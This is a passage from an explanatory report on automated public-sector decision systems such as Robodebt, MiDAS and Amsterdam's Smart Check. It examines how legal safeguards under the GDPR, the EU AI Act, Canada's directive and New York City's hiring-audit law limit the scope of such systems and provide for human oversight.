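| MiDAS | Claimants got poor explanations | Fraud findings as well as benefit decisions | None for many cases, weak for others | Faulty data and, allegedly, averaging |
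| Dutch childcare benefits | Staff did not know the reasons for a score | Used nationality | Present, but poorly informed | Discriminatory selection and harsh repayment rules |
| Smart Check | Minor cause: people could read the model | Narrow, advice only | Three employees | Inaccurate and biased in real use |

Robodebt is the hardest case for the argument that narrow systems are safer. It answered one question in a few steps, using arithmetic that a caseworker could do on paper. It would score very well on the measures that auditors use for neural networks. The commission called the system "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because coded rules stay in force until somebody changes them. If a clear rule is wrong, applying it consistently can repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times.

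Checkpoints would have helped more than the system's narrow scope did. A record of the debt calculation in Celik and Al-Hashimi's proposed form would list the assumption "this person earned the same amount every fortnight" and show that nobody had checked it. If the department had been required to get a payslip or an employer's confirmation before demanding money, it would have found most of the false debts. It would also have had to work far more slowly. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, staff could have completed about 87,000 between July 2015 and November 2019, so at most about a fifth as many people could have received a demand as actually did.

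But the department could have weakened such a checkpoint without removing it, as the 100,000 cases that staff handled in the first year show. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Those early cases suggest that the person also needs evidence about the individual case and permission to disagree with the rule. According to a whistle-blower, the department did not let its officers check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

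Someone also has to check the rule against the law before the system starts, and no limit on inputs, steps or actions can replace that check. Even if a caseworker had confirmed each tax figure and each division in Robodebt, every debt based only on averaging would still have been invalid.

Limiting the actions that MiDAS and Robodebt could take would have reduced the damage they did. If MiDAS had been able to send claimants questions but not findings of fraud, an error would at first have meant only that a claimant had to spend time dealing with a letter. A similar limit on Robodebt's demands for money would have had the same effect. The two Dutch models already had such a limit, because they only selected cases for staff to examine. An error in Amsterdam could still lead to a request for bank statements or a home visit, but the city tried the model on a limited group first, which capped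 the number of people exposed to such errors.

A narrow trial protects the public only if someone is prepared to accept a bad result. Australia and Amsterdam both ran pilots with worrying results. Amsterdam had said in advance what it would measure, and the responsible politician stopped the project when the model failed. In Australia, the commission found that managers measured success by the number of reviews and the savings.

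### The EU's data protection rules

Some of these safeguards are already law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

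Article 22 limits what software may do on its own, but an organisation can usually avoid it by having a person make the final decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

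This ruling matters when one organisation relies on another's conclusions. If a company sold fraud scores to the housing agency, and caseworkers refused nearly every tenant with a high score, the company could no longer assume that the caseworkers' signatures kept its scores outside Article 22. The ruling does not define how much influence counts as strong. A high rate of agreement with the scores would not settle this, so a court would need evidence of how caseworkers used them.

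Article 5 of the GDPR also restricts scope directly. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes, may not use it in ways incompatible with them, and may process only the data those purposes require. For example, a housing agency that collects payslips to calculate income cannot freely use them to train a model that predicts illness. These rules apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

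*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) argues for going further, because explanations of opaque models are only approximations and may mislead people who want to challenge a decision. Douglas would restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable models, and would not automate decisions that depend on predicting what people will choose to do. Robodebt would have met the first condition, which shows that an interpretable rule protects people only if someone with the power to stop it examines it critically.

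### Fixing a public system's capabilities in law

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, make a stronger argument for limiting scope in the public sector. They argue that before a public authority uses a system, a law should specify in some detail what the system may do. Software may in practice function as administrative rules, but code is not law, and citizens cannot look it up to find out what an authority may require of them.

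Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limitation of those rights to have a basis in law. In a case that Poland brought over EU copyright rules, the Court of Justice held that such a law must contain clear and precise rules on the limitation's scope and application, and that the need for these rules is "all the greater" when an automated process interferes with rights. Galetta and Hofmann conclude from this that legislators must settle the main criteria themselves and cannot leave them to whoever writes the software.

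Galetta and Hofmann also discuss a case about screening air passengers in Belgium, in which the court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review. They read the ruling narrowly, as excluding systems that keep people from finding out which information the software used, how it processed it and by what criteria, though it could also be read as a ban on machine learning for such screening. On their reading, an authority could train a model, freeze it, document it and have people review its results, but could not let it keep adjusting itself without human supervision.

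Besides a legal basis, they want the reasons for each decision to state what data the system used, how it processed the data, and how its output affected the outcome. A 2016 French law already lets people ask what criteria an algorithm uses and how it weights them, but Galetta and Hofmann consider the early experience disappointing, because details of how a system works may not help people understand their own case. In the wage-slip case, a general description of the software would be less useful to the tenant than the sentence "we treated your slip as four weeks' pay", which would let the tenant find the error at once.

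They are sceptical of human review in name only. An officer who "pushes the final button" may have no time to search all the databases again, and will have to do much more work to justify departing from the system's proposal. For the same reason, they doubt that a legislator can draw a clear line between decisions that involve discretion and those that software can make alone, as Norway has tried to do. Software already processes more than 70% of applications to Norway's student loan fund and most of the country's housing benefit applications.

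Their proposal would have made Robodebt much harder to start. The plan that went to Australian ministers did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. If the government had needed a law allowing it to assume steady earnings without evidence, members of parliament and welfare groups could have read the bill and objected. Parliament might still have passed it, and the scheme would then have been lawful but just as inaccurate for people with irregular work. A legal basis can settle who authorised a system and for what purpose, but somebody still has to test whether the system works.

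The proposal fits version B of the housing system better than version A. A legislator can specify that the software may read a pay period, apply an income formula and refer unclear slips to a caseworker. A general language model that reads the whole file and proposes an outcome is harder to describe as precisely. Galetta and Hofmann note that access to such a model's code would not reveal how it reached an individual decision. One disadvantage of precise laws is that an agency may have to wait for parliament to correct a faulty rule.

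### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or has to pay them back. Three of these duties are particularly relevant to scope and oversight:

- **Intended purpose:** the developer must state what the system is for and under which conditions, and the organisation that uses it must follow the instructions.
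- **Logging:** the system must be able to record events automatically, and those who control the logs must normally keep them for at least six months.
- **Human oversight:** the developer must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation must give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

The first duty limits scope, but mostly to whatever the developer chooses to declare. It also gives some protection against scope creep, because a company that changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the developer's duties. The second duty helps auditors, but six months is short when Robodebt reached back about five years and MiDAS reopened cases from 2007. The third mainly adds a reviewer, and the Act does not set how much time that reviewer must have for each case. Green's objection,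 that such policies rely on people to correct errors they often miss, applies here too. None of these duties requires a system to produce intermediate results that someone can check separately, so version A could comply.

The Act does impose fewer duties for some narrowly designed systems. A system that would otherwise be high-risk may fall outside that category if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. One of the Act's examples is turning unstructured data into structured data, so the housing agency's payslip reader might well qualify. The agency would then have fewer duties for the part that mistakes a month's wages for four weeks' pay, even though every later step relies on its reading. This exemption makes sense only if the rules for the whole process cover the payslip reader's errors.

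Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, whose definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Sun also noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. The Dutch student finance agency's three-factor rule might fall outside the Act for the same reason, but the Act would cover Smart Check, which was trained on about 3,400 past investigations.

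Under the Act as adopted, most of these high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. The date that binds an agency depends on whether that amendment took effect before August 2026.

### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and, unlike the AI Act, also covers systems that use simple rules. A department must complete an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels based on how seriously it could affect people. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the assessment and update it when the system's functions or scope change. It must also consult its lawyers from the start of the project.

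This last duty comes closest of these rules to the check that Robodebt lacked, though Australian officials had legal advice and carried on. The duty to update the assessment makes a department record any widening of a system's scope, but doesn't prevent it.

| Rule | How it limits scope | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | Restricts the data and its later uses | No case-by-case review |
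| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts decisions made solely by software | A person decides, or reviews on request |
| Galetta and Hofmann's reading of the Charter | A law fixes the system's main criteria and powers | People can review the result and the reasons |
| AI Act, intended purpose | Ties use to the declared purpose and conditions | The organisation follows the instructions |
| AI Act, human oversight | Not directly | A trained person can override or stop the system |
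| Canada's directive | Requires a new look when scope changes | A person makes the final decision at higher levels |

None of these rules sets a maximum number of steps between checks or limits how many decisions a reviewer may sign in a day. An agency could satisfy most of them with a single undivided system and a caseworker who has little time to review each decision.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a clear way to seek review, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a statutory duty for departments to help the ombudsman. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that the reforms since then better protect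 against violations of individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The drive for savings behind Robodebt was presumably one of those causes, and checkpoints and published algorithms do not remove it.

### New York City's mandatory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

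The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that they had checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without a report might have no tool or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. Nian and colleagues call this kind of verdict "undecidable". Employers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing a list of the tools they use and why they consider any of them exempt, but the law does not require them to.

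In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, yet three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Job applicants would rarely know enough to complain anyway, because they cannot see how the tool scored anyone else.

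The law has two other weaknesses that better enforcement would not fix. It requires an audit but sets no result that a tool has to achieve, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. Each audit also covers only one tool. In a hiring process with several stages, every tool could have an acceptable ratio while the ratio for the whole process is worse, and nobody has to publish that overall ratio.
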